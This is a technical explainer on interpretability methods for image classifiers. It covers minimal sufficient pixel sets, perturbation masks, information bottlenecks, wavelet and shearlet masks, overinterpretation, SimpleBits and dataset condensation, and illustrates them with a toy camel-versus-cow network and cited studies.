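A 32-by-32-pixel image has 2<sup>1024</sup> subsets of pixels, or about 10<sup>308</sup>. Checking that one of them is sufficient takes a single run of the network, but confirming that it is minimal may require ruling out every smaller subset of it. Kelly and Chockler show that this kind of problem is co-NP-complete, roughly meaning that no known method avoids an exponentially long search in the worst case.

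Showing the network more of the picture can change its answer, which makes the search much harder. Kelly and Chockler reduced a photograph that ResNet-50 classifies as a ladybug to a sufficient set of pixels. When they restored at most 20 more pixels, the answer changed to "eft", a young newt. The camel network would do something similar if the cow score were 7 instead of 5. The camel score is 8 for sand alone, 6 for sand and sky, and 10 for the whole photograph, so the answer would change from camel to cow and back to camel.

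Practical methods therefore find sets of pixels that are sufficient but possibly larger than necessary. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, use backward selection. They repeatedly mask the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least until every pixel is masked, then restore pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. For an ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels, this would take about 4 billion runs of the network. To avoid most of these runs, they mask 100 pixels per step and use gradients to estimate the effect of masking each pixel, which gives the estimates for all pixels at once. This version processes 32 pictures in one or two minutes.

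Kelly and Chockler use ReX, a program that needs no gradients. It divides the picture into four blocks, tests which combinations of blocks are enough for the network to give the same answer, splits the useful blocks further, and repeats the process from different starting divisions. From the results, ReX ranks the pixels, then restores them in that order until the network again predicts the original class.

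In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) adapt delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program. They search over a network's last feature maps, or over the patches entering a transformer's final block, instead of pixels. Suppose a network has eight of these units and only units 2 and 4 matter. Masking units 5 to 8 leaves the prediction unchanged, so the algorithm discards them. It cannot discard either half of the remaining four, so it tries smaller pieces, drops unit 1 and then unit 3, and stops. The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single unit changes the prediction. This is weaker than minimality, because removing several units together might still preserve the prediction.

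When the last layer adds up the units' contributions, Khadka and colleagues test each unit only once and state that the guarantee still holds. It can fail if some units lower the class's score. In the camel network, where the cow score is 7, a single pass keeps the animal because the camel score without it is 6, keeps the sand (2 without it) and drops the sky (12 without it). Sand alone would then be enough, but the program does not test the animal again.

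DD-CAM's heatmaps did best in 15 of 18 comparisons with Grad-CAM and related methods on ImageNet. Three of the 18 measure only compactness, and three others include it in a combined score. On chest X-rays, DD-CAM's overlap with radiologists' boxes was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the next best method, although this tests whether the heatmaps are plausible to people rather than what the network relied on. A feature map covers the whole picture, so a sufficient set of feature maps doesn't identify a sufficient set of pixels.

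### Optimising a mask for one picture

Another approach lets each pixel fade gradually, so that gradients can guide the search. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel *u* a mask value *m*(*u*) between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (kept). If *x*<sub>m</sub> is the resulting picture and *f*<sub>c</sub> the probability of class *c*, they look for a small region that preserves the class by solving

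min<sub>m</sub> *λ* Σ<sub>u</sub> *m*(*u*) − *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*<sub>m</sub>)

The first term penalises the area kept, and the second rewards a high class probability. To find a small region whose loss destroys the prediction, they instead solve

min<sub>m</sub> *λ* Σ<sub>u</sub> (1 − *m*(*u*)) + *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*<sub>m</sub>)

The first problem corresponds to sufficiency and the second to necessity. Most of the experiments use the second, blurring the masked region and taking 300 gradient steps per picture. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask removed a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon and the jar separately by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the training pictures for this class seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

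Gradient search can also find masks that work for the wrong reason. Neural networks react strangely to some patterns, and a mask that can vary freely at every pixel can produce them. One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks added fine swirls around the rim of a cup. Another left a pole in place and added sharp marks to the sky. Both made the network misclassify the picture, but they reveal little about how it handles normal photographs.

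Fong and Vedaldi's remedy is to make such patterns hard to draw. They optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it, penalise differences between neighbouring values, and shift the picture randomly by a few pixels at each step so that the mask cannot depend on exact alignment. The second problem then becomes

min<sub>m</sub> *λ*<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>u</sub> (1 − *m*(*u*)) + *λ*<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>u</sub> |∇*m*(*u*)|<sup>β</sup> + E<sub>shift</sub>[*f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*<sub>m</sub>)]

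where ∇*m*(*u*) is the change in the mask around pixel *u*. As a check, they reduced the masks for 5,000 pictures to simple blobs and applied them with blur, noise and a constant colour. The class probability fell quickly with all three, which suggests that the regions mattered and not just the fine pattern of the mask. The restrictions have a cost, because the method often misses very small objects.

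The result also depends on *λ*, and nothing about the network determines the right value for it. Suppose one mask keeps 10% of a picture and scores 8, while another keeps 30% and scores 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per percentage point of area, the larger mask has the higher net score, 8.5 to 7.5. With a penalty of 0.2, the smaller mask does, 6 to 4.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid this choice by fixing the area. For each of several areas *a*, they look for the smooth mask *m*<sub>a</sub> that gives the highest class score, and then report the smallest area that reaches a target, usually the score *S* of the whole picture:

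*a*<sub>min</sub> = min{*a* : *S*(*x*<sub>m<sub>a</sub></sub>) ≥ *S*(*x*)}

Fong and colleagues enforce the mask's area by sorting its values and comparing them with a list containing the right number of zeros and ones. For four pixels and an area of 50%, the list is 0, 0, 1, 1, so a mask with sorted values 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 1 has a penalty of 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0² = 0.14. Their claim that no smaller mask can reach the target holds only if the search finds the best mask for each area, and only among smooth masks of the sizes they tried.

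For a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole. A mask can raise the score by removing evidence against the class, such as the sky in the camel network. Fong and colleagues report that, below the final area, larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones for 98.45% of pictures. This is consistent with the ladybug example, because Fong and colleagues compared the best mask of each size, while Kelly and Chockler added particular pixels to a particular set.

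### Limiting information with noise

A mask can also act inside the network. Information bottleneck attribution, which Karl Schulz and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds noise to the activations of one layer and looks for the most noise that the prediction can tolerate. Each activation *r* becomes

*z* = *s* · *r* + (1 − *s*) · *ε*

where *s* is between 0 and 1, and *ε* is random noise with the mean and variance that this activation has across many pictures. With *s* = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and with *s* = 0 only noise remains. The method chooses the values of *s* for one picture by minimising

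prediction error for the class + *β* · information let through

The information term measures how far the distribution of *z* is from pure noise. If *r* is measured in standard deviations from its mean, the cost is

−ln(1 − *s*) + ½[(1 − *s*)² + *s*²*r*² − 1]

Letting through half of an activation that is two standard deviations above its mean counts as about 1.2 bits of information, and letting through nine tenths counts as about 4.9 bits. Adding up the bits at each position gives a heatmap that is easier to interpret than one made of arbitrary importance scores. Where the heatmap shows zero bits, the network reached its decision with only noise at that position.

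This approach has two limitations. As with Grad-CAM, a position can depend on pixels well outside it, so zero bits at a position doesn't mean the pixels directly beneath it were irrelevant. The noise also matches each activation's usual mean and variance but not the relationships between activations, so the later layers may receive combinations that no photograph would produce. InputIBA, mentioned earlier for its results in ROAR, extends the approach to individual pixels.

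### Masking wavelets and shearlets

A pixel mask must keep or discard an object's outline and texture together, because both occupy the same pixels. CartoonX, which Stefan Kolek and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this by masking wavelet coefficients. These coefficients describe an image as a coarse average plus details at finer and finer scales, and the image can be rebuilt exactly from them.

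Suppose a row of four pixels has brightness 10, 8, 2 and 4. The simplest wavelet transform stores the overall average (6), the difference between each half's average and the overall average (+3 and −3), and the fine variation within each half (±1). Without the fine variation, the row becomes 9, 9, 3, 3. This removes the texture on either side but keeps the edge in the middle, which a mask that only keeps or blacks out whole pixels cannot do.

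CartoonX looks for the fewest coefficients that keep the network's output close to the original when noise replaces the rest:

min<sub>m</sub> E<sub>v</sub>[distance(*f*(*x*), *f*(*T*(*m* ⊙ *h* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ *v*)))] + *λ* Σ *m*

Here *h* is the list of coefficients, *v* is the noise and *T* turns coefficients back into a picture. Photographs are mostly smooth areas separated by edges, and both take few coefficients to describe, so the results tend to look like cartoons. If the result keeps a camel's outline but not its fur, the outline was enough for that network to keep its decision.

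One coarse wavelet coefficient can cover a large area, so CartoonX sometimes leaves blurry patches that are hard to interpret. To remove these patches, ShearletX (Kolek and others, 2023) adds a penalty on the total brightness of the remaining image. It also replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated and directional, so they can represent a curved edge with fewer coefficients.

ShearletX also addresses the misleading edges that can appear when masked pixels are filled with a plain colour. If a pixel mask keeps the first pixel of a uniform row of 9, 9, 9, 9 and blacks out the rest, the result is 9, 0, 0, 0, which contains an edge that was not in the picture. Someone looking at the explanation may take that edge for part of the object. Kolek and colleagues count the edges in the explanation that the original lacks. They also prove, for an idealised version of the transform, that masking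 shearlet coefficients cannot create an edge where the picture had none. The simplified picture can still be out-of-distribution in other ways.

### Overinterpretation

Without any smoothness requirement, sufficient sets can be extremely small. Carter and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 1,024 pixels. On average, about 25 pixels (2 to 3%) were enough for 99% confidence. For Inception v3 on ImageNet, 9% of the picture was enough for 90% confidence. Most of these sets look like scattered dots. In a picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mainly on the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

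Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a network finds strong evidence for a class in image regions that mean nothing to people. Four volunteers who saw only the top-ranked 5% of pixels in CIFAR-10 images chose the right class 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they saw half the pixels, they were right 68% of the time.

Carter and colleagues tested whether such pixels carry real information about the label. They reduced every training and test image to its top-ranked pixels (5% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet) and trained new networks on the reduced images. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels.

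| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | Accuracy, ImageNet (Inception v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Whole | Selected pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| Whole | Random pixels | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Selected pixels | Selected pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Random pixels | Random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

The new networks did almost as well on the selected pixels as the original networks did on whole pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels are valid statistical signals in the datasets, which a network can use to score well without learning what the objects look like. A high test score therefore doesn't show that a network recognises objects as people do. Carter and colleagues add that a faithful explanation of such a network should look nonsensical, and that methods designed to produce sensible-looking maps may hide the problem.

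The random control on ImageNet weakens the first conclusion. A random tenth of the pixels gave 64.5% accuracy, only 7 points less than the selected tenth. When a network was allowed five guesses, the random pixels did slightly better, with 85.4% against 83.7%. This agrees with the random control in ROAR, so most of the ImageNet result may reflect how redundant photographs are.

On CIFAR-10 the selected pixels have a large advantage, but they were selected using the original network, to preserve its prediction. The choice of pixels can therefore encode that prediction, much as the shapes of the holes leaked the class in ROAR, and a new network could learn to reproduce the prediction from the choice of pixels. The accuracies fit this explanation. The new ResNet-18 networks scored 95.0%, almost exactly the original's accuracy. On whole images their accuracy fell to 21%, though whole images are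 out-of-distribution for them.

The sets are also specific to one network. A ResNet-18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that networks can learn many different patterns from the same data. It may also mean that the search exploits quirks of one network, as Fong and Vedaldi's unrestricted masks did. The selected pixels keep their original colours, but scattered on a uniform background they form a pattern that was not in the photograph.

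The location of the sufficient pixels depends partly on the search method. On ImageNet, they were concentrated along the image borders, and Carter and colleagues infer that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the same gradient-based search also tended to select pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10, whereas an exhaustive search on the same networks did not. The sufficiency of the border pixels is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on them when given the whole image.

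### Different networks and different sets

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average sufficient set covered 5 to 8% of the picture for the EVA and ConvNeXt networks, 10 to 16% for the other vision transformers, 13 to 14% for ResNets and 23 to 25% for Inception networks. They suggest that the large models with small sets may be overfitting, but acknowledge that these models may also cope better with masked pictures. The second explanation seems quite likely, because EVA and the version of ConvNeXt they used both learned from partly masked images before learning to classify.

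Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no pixels. Between the best networks of each family, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. These values are low partly because the sets differ in size. The average EVA Giant set covers 5.4% of the picture and the average Inception V4 set covers 23%, so the coefficient would be only 0.38 even if the first lay entirely inside the second. The actual value for this pair was 0.14, so the networks seem to need different pixels.

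Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found larger ones, by about 2.6% of the picture's area. The studies used different networks and data. Carter and colleagues also required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the top class stay the same. Set size is therefore not yet a reliable sign of an error.

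A single network can also have several minimal sets for the same picture. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) show three for one photograph of a bird (a bee-eater). Each is a group of superpixels that gives ResNet-50 at least 90% of its original score when everything else is blurred. Someone shown only one of these sets would not know that the others exist. Rathore and Tadepalli find the sets with a beam search, which keeps a short list of promising candidates and develops each one further. They then translate the sets into parts such as "head, wing and beak" and look for a short list of combinations that covers most pictures of the class.

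The sets are much larger when they must preserve more than the label. In Kelly and Chockler's tests, a sufficient set took up about 4% of the picture on average, but a set that was sufficient, necessary and gave the original confidence took up about 53%. For a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient set kept the right label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture. A complete set raised the confidence to 0.757, and ReX had to add pixels until the set covered 82% of the picture to bring it back down to 0.6. The added pixels evidently included some that lowered the network's confidence, which the smallest sufficient set does not need.

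Sufficiency is less helpful when the network's answer is that something is absent. If a network classifies a completely black scan as "no tumour", the empty set of pixels is sufficient for that answer. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, therefore ask what would change the answer. They take pixel values from the sufficient or complete set of a similar scan that the network classified as diseased, and shift the pixels in a small area of the healthy-looking scan towards those values until the classification changes.

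### Preserving the activations as well as the answer

A reduced picture can keep the answer while the network reaches it in a different way. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, try to prevent this by requiring the network's internal activations to stay similar too. They train a small network to produce a mask *m* of zeros and ones, which gives the reduced picture *e* = *m* ⊙ *x*. (Masks from networks trained to explain many pictures come later.) Their main addition to the objective is

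*L*<sub>act</sub> = Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> *α*<sub>ℓ</sub> · distance(*φ*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*), *φ*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*e*))

where *φ*<sub>ℓ</sub> stands for the activations of layer *ℓ* and *α*<sub>ℓ</sub> for the weight of that layer. Other terms preserve the class probabilities and the top class, penalise the mask's area, favour connected regions, and require the answer to survive when random content replaces the masked pixels.

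The three readings of the camel network can stand in for its activations. For the whole photograph they are 3, 4 and 1. The table shows the squared distance from these values, plus a penalty for each part kept:

| Parts kept | Squared distance | With a penalty of 0.5 per part | With a penalty of 2 per part | With a penalty of 20 per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 10 | 10.5 | 12 | 30 |
| Animal and sand | 1 | 2 | 5 | 41 |
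| All three | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 60 |

A small penalty removes nothing, a medium penalty removes only the sky, and a large penalty removes everything except the sand. A search that ignores the activations also leaves only the sand.

Suhail and colleagues weighted the area term heavily. Their masks for a ResNet-18 kept about 5% of a picture of a dog and about 2% of a picture of an otter, mostly its face and fur. It's hard to see how 2% of the pixels could reproduce the activations of the whole picture, and the paper doesn't report how closely they matched. The network was more confident on the reduced dog picture than on the original, so even the output had changed somewhat. The paper shows a few example pictures from a single network and doesn't compare these masks with ones made without the activation term, so it's unclear how much that term contributes.

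## Simplicity measured in bits and the learned simplification of whole images

A mask keeps, fades or replaces the content at each place in a picture, but it can't turn busy gravel into a smoother patch that the network treats the same way. SimpleBits, which Robin Schirrmeister, Rosanne Liu, Sara Hooker and Tonio Ball introduced in 2022, can change an image in any way, and it measures simplicity by the number of bits needed to encode the result. Schirrmeister and colleagues use it while a classifier is learning, when building tiny artificial training sets, and on single images after training. Only the last use gives a post-hoc explanation in the usual sense.

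### Why plain images have short codes

SimpleBits gets its bit counts from a generative model, a network that assigns a probability to every possible image. The best code for such a model uses −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits for an image of probability *p*, so likely images take fewer bits than unlikely ones. Bits per dimension is this length divided by the number *d* of colour values in the image:

bpd(*x*) = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*) / *d*

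A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 · 32 · 3 = 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. It takes 24,576 bits uncompressed, at 8 bits per dimension, and 3,072 bits (384 bytes) when compressed to 1 bit per dimension.

Plain images have short codes because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually alike. Suppose a model predicts a row of grey pixels one at a time. It assigns a probability of one half to the next pixel repeating the last value and divides the other half equally among the remaining 255 values. A repeated value then takes 1 bit and a new value about 9. If the first pixel takes 8 bits, the row 9, 9, 9, 9 takes 11 bits (2.75 per pixel) and the row 9, 2, 7, 4 takes 35 (8.75 per pixel). A model can learn these probabilities from photographs and give a blank image a very short code even if its training data contained no blank images.

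Real generative models show the same pattern. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained Glow, a widely used generative model, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Glow gave shorter codes to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. Images of a single colour had the shortest codes and random noise the longest. Averaging the noise over larger and larger blocks steadily shortened its code. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its compressed file size was below −0.9.

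Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also assign higher likelihood to simpler images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found that blurring photographs of faces always made them more likely under the model. The most likely images they could produce were blurry or looked like cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. They also report a 97% correlation between likelihood and an image's information content, as measured by its PNG file size. That comparison included heavily blurred copies, which probably made the correlation higher than it would be among ordinary photographs. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) also reports that complexity strongly affects these likelihoods.

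Bits per dimension is therefore a reasonable measure of visual simplicity, and Schirrmeister and colleagues show that Glow, a diffusion model and a third kind of generative model all rank sample images roughly as a person would. But an image with a short code can still be atypical. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the images to which a model gives the highest probability density from the typical ones. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence takes 737 bits to encode but will almost certainly never occur, while a typical sequence with 600 heads takes about 971. An image simplified to very few bits may be just as unusual, so a classifier's response to it may be a poor guide to how it classifies ordinary photographs.

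A penalty on bits favors removing content that takes many bits to encode, even if the network uses it. A clear blue sky takes very few bits, so it may survive in a simplified image because the network uses it or because removing it would save too little to matter. Fine gravel takes many bits, so its survival is better evidence that it served some purpose.

### A simplifier trained together with the classifier

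In the first setting, a second network, the simplifier, turns each training image *x* into a simplified image *x*<sub>sim</sub> of the same size, and the classifier learns from the simplified images. An objective that only rewarded correct answers on these images and penalised their bits would fail, because the simplifier could recognise the class itself and output a plain red image for every camel and a plain blue one for every cow. The classifier would then be perfect on the simplified images, which would need hardly any bits but would show nothing of what a camel looks like.

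SimpleBits prevents this by checking what the classifier learns about the original images. It takes one training step on the simplified images, which turns the classifier *f* into a slightly different classifier *f*′, and then tests *f*′ on the originals. With *ℓ* for the classification error and *y* for the label, the loss is

*L* = 10 · *ℓ*(*f*′(*x*), *y*) + *ℓ*(*f*(*x*<sub>sim</sub>), *y*) + *ℓ*(*f*′(*x*<sub>sim</sub>), *y*) + *λ* · bits(*x*<sub>sim</sub>)

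Unrolling passes gradients back through the classifier's training step, so the simplifier learns which changes to its images would have helped the classifier learn more about the originals.

An example with three pixels shows why this works. The first pixel represents a digit, and its value, 1 or −1, determines the label. The second represents a piece of clothing and is 1 in both training pictures. The third is an empty corner and is always 0. The two pictures are therefore (1, 1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 1, 0) with label −1. For a linear classifier that starts with zero weights, one training step adds a multiple of Σ *y* · *x*<sub>sim</sub> to the weights.

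| What the simplifier outputs | Simplified pictures | Change in the weights | Gain in the correct score on the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Digit only | (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Clothing only | (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| A code for the label in the corner | (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 2) | 0 |

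The classifier learns nothing about the originals from the code in the corner, because that corner is empty in the originals. The clothing adds nothing to what the classifier learns from the digit, so the simplifier can remove the clothing to save bits.

The factor of 10 is there because the gradients that pass through the unrolled step are much smaller than the others. Schirrmeister and colleagues also switched off the bit penalty for any image on which the updated classifier's error exceeded 0.1. If *ℓ* is the usual cross-entropy, simplification continued only while the updated classifier gave the correct class of the original a probability of at least 90%.

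The first tests used four composite datasets, in which each image combined content that determined the label with an injected distractor. The simplifier removed the distractors and largely kept the rest. This is a success for the training objective, because the simplifier was not told which part was which.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what networks rely on, because the simplifier removed the distractor from the training images before the classifier saw them. An ordinary network trained on the composites might ignore the distractor or respond to it. If the distractor is blended into the digit rather than placed beside it, the network may even use the surrounding pixels to work out what to subtract, as the camel network uses the sky. SimpleBits does this subtraction in the simplifier and shows only the clean digit. The experiment therefore shows what a classifier can learn the task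 from. The simplifier would also keep a spurious feature such as sand, because it helps classify the original images too.

### Accuracy on simplified training images

The next experiments used datasets with no injected distractors: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained the simplifier with different values of *λ*, then trained new classifiers on its images and tested them on the originals. Stronger simplification lowered accuracy, especially on more complex datasets. The classifiers were small versions of a standard network, chosen for speed, which reach 91.2% on CIFAR-10 without simplification, compared with 94.0% for a larger version. Simplified images also made smaller PNG files, which confirms that the reduction in size wasn't specific to Glow.

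For comparison, they simplified the training images in three other ways: blurring, JPEG compression at various quality levels, and a simplifier trained to reduce the bits while keeping the squared difference from the original small. At a given number of bits per dimension, all three gave lower accuracy than SimpleBits.

The comparison shows that the unrolled step preserves information that a general-purpose compressor loses. However, SimpleBits was the only one of the four methods that used the labels, and the largest term in its loss is very close to the quantity the test measured, so it was expected to beat blurring. A mask trained with the same labels would have been a stronger baseline and would have shown whether freely altering the image is an advantage.

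Some of the simplified CIFAR-10 images suggest that the classifier may rely on shortcuts. Images classified as cars kept a red texture, planes kept a blue colour, and horses kept a reddish-brown texture. Ships had a dark lower half and a bright upper half. Schirrmeister and colleagues selected these examples and describe the features as potentially spurious. They suggest checking whether the same features affect normally trained classifiers. That check is needed because their own classifier had learned from images in which little else was left.

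### Condensed datasets and chest X-rays

SimpleBits can also simplify a whole training set. Dataset condensation, also called dataset distillation, replaces thousands of training images with a few artificial ones, sometimes just one per class, from which a new network can still learn the task. Schirrmeister and colleagues build on a version that Bo Zhao and Hakan Bilen published in 2021. It adjusts the artificial images *X*<sub>s</sub> until they produce nearly the same training gradients as the real images *X*<sub>r</sub>. SimpleBits adds a penalty for their bits:

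min over *X*<sub>s</sub> of distance(∇*ℓ*(*X*<sub>s</sub>), ∇*ℓ*(*X*<sub>r</sub>)) + *λ* · bits(*X*<sub>s</sub>)

The gradients here are with respect to the network's weights. Condensed images tend to look noisy. The penalty makes them smoother, and networks trained on the smoother images lose almost no accuracy. In another test, a classifier learned house numbers, then handwritten digits, then digits from a postal collection, and used condensed images to avoid forgetting the earlier tasks. Its final accuracy, averaged over the three tasks, stayed about the same when the condensed images had roughly a ninth of the bits per dimension. Accuracy was far lower without any condensed images.

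A condensed set is appealing as an explanation because a person can look at all of it. Schirrmeister and colleagues condensed sets of chest X-rays, including scans labelled for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They report that the condensed X-rays showed known radiological features.

This agreement with medical knowledge makes the images plausible, but it doesn't show that a network trained on the full collection relies on those features. That requires a different test, such as editing the features in real scans and recording the network's outputs. Looking for known signs is also a poor way to find unknown ones. If a network uses a marker on the film, the simplified images would reveal this only if the marker survived both the condensation and the bit penalty, and someone then noticed it.

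There are more general reasons to doubt that condensed images describe a fully trained network. In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied images condensed from CIFAR-10 by four methods, including gradient matching. They compared networks trained on these images with ordinary networks of similar accuracy, some trained on small random samples of the real images and others trained on all the real images but stopped early. The predictions of the networks trained on condensed images agreed more with those of the networks stopped early.

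Yang and colleagues also trained a network on real images for 300 steps and tested it on the condensed images as it learned. After about step 150, its accuracy on the condensed images stopped improving, although its accuracy on real test images was still rising. They conclude that condensed images mostly store what a network learns early in training. For example, if a network first separates camels from cows by colour and later also uses the shape of the hump, the condensed images may show mainly the colour.

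Condensed images can also be unlike any real image. Some contain pixel values outside the valid range. For one of the four methods, clipping these values to the range reduced the resulting network's accuracy from 58% to 44%, so a person who looks at a condensed image on a screen may not see everything the network learns from. Adding between 2 and 50 real images per class to a condensed set of 10 per class sometimes made the network worse, whereas adding real images to other real images helped.

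Yang and colleagues did find meaning in individual images. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects each prediction. One condensed image of a car mainly affected the classification of yellow cars, and another affected the classification of cars in parking lots. This method connects an artificial image to real ones and reveals more than inspecting it by eye.

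Condensation can make a shortcut seem more or less important than it is in the original data. *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* (2024) reports that condensation amplified a colour bias, because colour is easy to learn and useful for matching the real data, but suppressed a bias consisting of image corruptions. The strength of a feature in a condensed set is therefore a poor guide to its strength in the original data, let alone to its role in a particular network trained on those data.

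### Condensed images for networks that are already trained

Most condensation methods start from networks with random weights. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, instead use large vision transformers that have already learned general features without class labels. They keep the transformer fixed and train only a linear classifier on top of it. If *W* is a random linear classifier, they choose one artificial image per class to minimise

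1 − cos(∂*ℓ*<sub>real</sub>/∂*W*, ∂*ℓ*<sub>syn</sub>/∂*W*)

This makes the artificial images change the classifier's weights in the same direction as the real images do. The images now depend on what one particular transformer extracts from a picture, so they are closer to an explanation of that transformer. With DINOv2 features, a classifier trained on one artificial image per class reached 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 50.3% for one random real image per class and 83.0% for all 1.3 million real images.

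Cazenavette and colleagues tested the images as explanations on Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds in which each breed has its own background during training. Bulldogs appear in forests, corgis in deserts, dachshunds in mountains and labradors in snow. In the test pictures, the backgrounds are switched. A classifier trained on all the real pictures scored 78.1% with DINOv2 features and 35.8% with features from MoCo v3, another transformer. The artificial images seem to show why, as those made with DINOv2 contain recognisable dogs, while those made with MoCo v3 show little except the backgrounds.

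This is better evidence than the X-rays, because switching the backgrounds tests the classifier directly and doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the artificial images. The artificial images still don't match the test results exactly. Every background in the test belonged to a different breed during training, so a classifier that used only backgrounds would score close to 0%, not 25%. The MoCo v3 classifier scored 35.8%, which suggests that it also learned something about the dogs, though its artificial images barely show this. The other two transformers scored about 50%, and it would be useful to know whether people could have placed them between DINOv2 and MoCo v3 from the images alone.

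The appearance of the images also depends on choices unrelated to the transformer. Cazenavette and colleagues build each image from layers of increasing resolution, which discourages fine, noisy patterns. When they optimised the pixels directly, the images became much less coherent, yet average accuracy with the same transformer on a 100-class version of ImageNet fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%. So two sets of images can look very different to a person and still train a classifier almost equally well. When images made with one transformer were used to train classifiers on the others, optimising the pixels directly lowered accuracy much more, from 77.8% to 67.1%. The noisy patterns were therefore probably specific to the transformer used to make them. Removing them makes the images easier to read but may hide something that this transformer responds to.

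SimpleBits faces the same trade-off. A bit penalty suppresses noisy patterns because they are expensive to encode, whether or not the network uses them.

### Simplifying a single image after training

A network that has finished training has no training step to unroll, so SimpleBits simulates one. It multiplies the network's weights by a factor between 0.8 and 0.95, which weakens everything the network has learned, then searches for the simplified image that would best help restore the original prediction.

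The method gives every weight its own factor *s* and calculates how a small change in that factor would affect the gap between the original prediction *h* and the weakened network's prediction. It does this for the original image and for the simplified one:

*G*(*x*) = ∇<sub>s</sub> KL(*h*(*x*) ‖ *h*<sub>weak</sub>(*x*)), *G*(*x*<sub>sim</sub>) = ∇<sub>s</sub> KL(*h*(*x*) ‖ *h*<sub>weak</sub>(*x*<sub>sim</sub>))

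The simplified image should make these two gradients point in the same direction in each layer of the network. Only the weights with a negative gradient for the original image count, because strengthening those weights would help to restore the prediction. The complete loss is

*L* = cosine distance(*G*(*x*), *G*(*x*<sub>sim</sub>)) + prediction differences + *λ* · bits(*x*<sub>sim</sub>)

where the middle term keeps the predictions for the two images close, both in the full network and in the weakened one.

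The invented camel network illustrates what this preserves. The animal adds 4 to its camel score for the photograph, the sand adds 8, and the sky subtracts 2, for a total of 10. If the weights shrink by 10% and the cow score stays at 5, the camel score drops to 9 and the probability of "camel" falls from 99.3% to 98.2%. Strengthening the animal and sand weights would help restore that probability, but strengthening the sky weight would lower it further, so the method leaves that weight out of the comparison.

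| Simplified image | Camel score | Cosine distance between gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged photograph | 10 | 0 |
| Sand alone | 8 | 0.11 |
| Animal and sand under a black sky | 12 | 2 |
| Animal and slightly duller sand (*g* = 3) under a black sky | 10 | 0.01 |

Sand alone is enough to produce the answer, but it matches the gradients less well because it leaves out the animal's contribution. SimpleBits can therefore keep evidence that a search for the smallest sufficient set would discard. The third image has the largest possible distance because, without the sky, even the weakened network is more confident than the original was, and the gradients reverse.

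The last image avoids this by making the sand duller. It has the same score as the photograph and almost the same gradients, but nothing in it shows that the network uses the sky. Unlike a mask that only keeps or removes pixels, a method that can repaint the image can compensate for a missing suppressor by altering another part.

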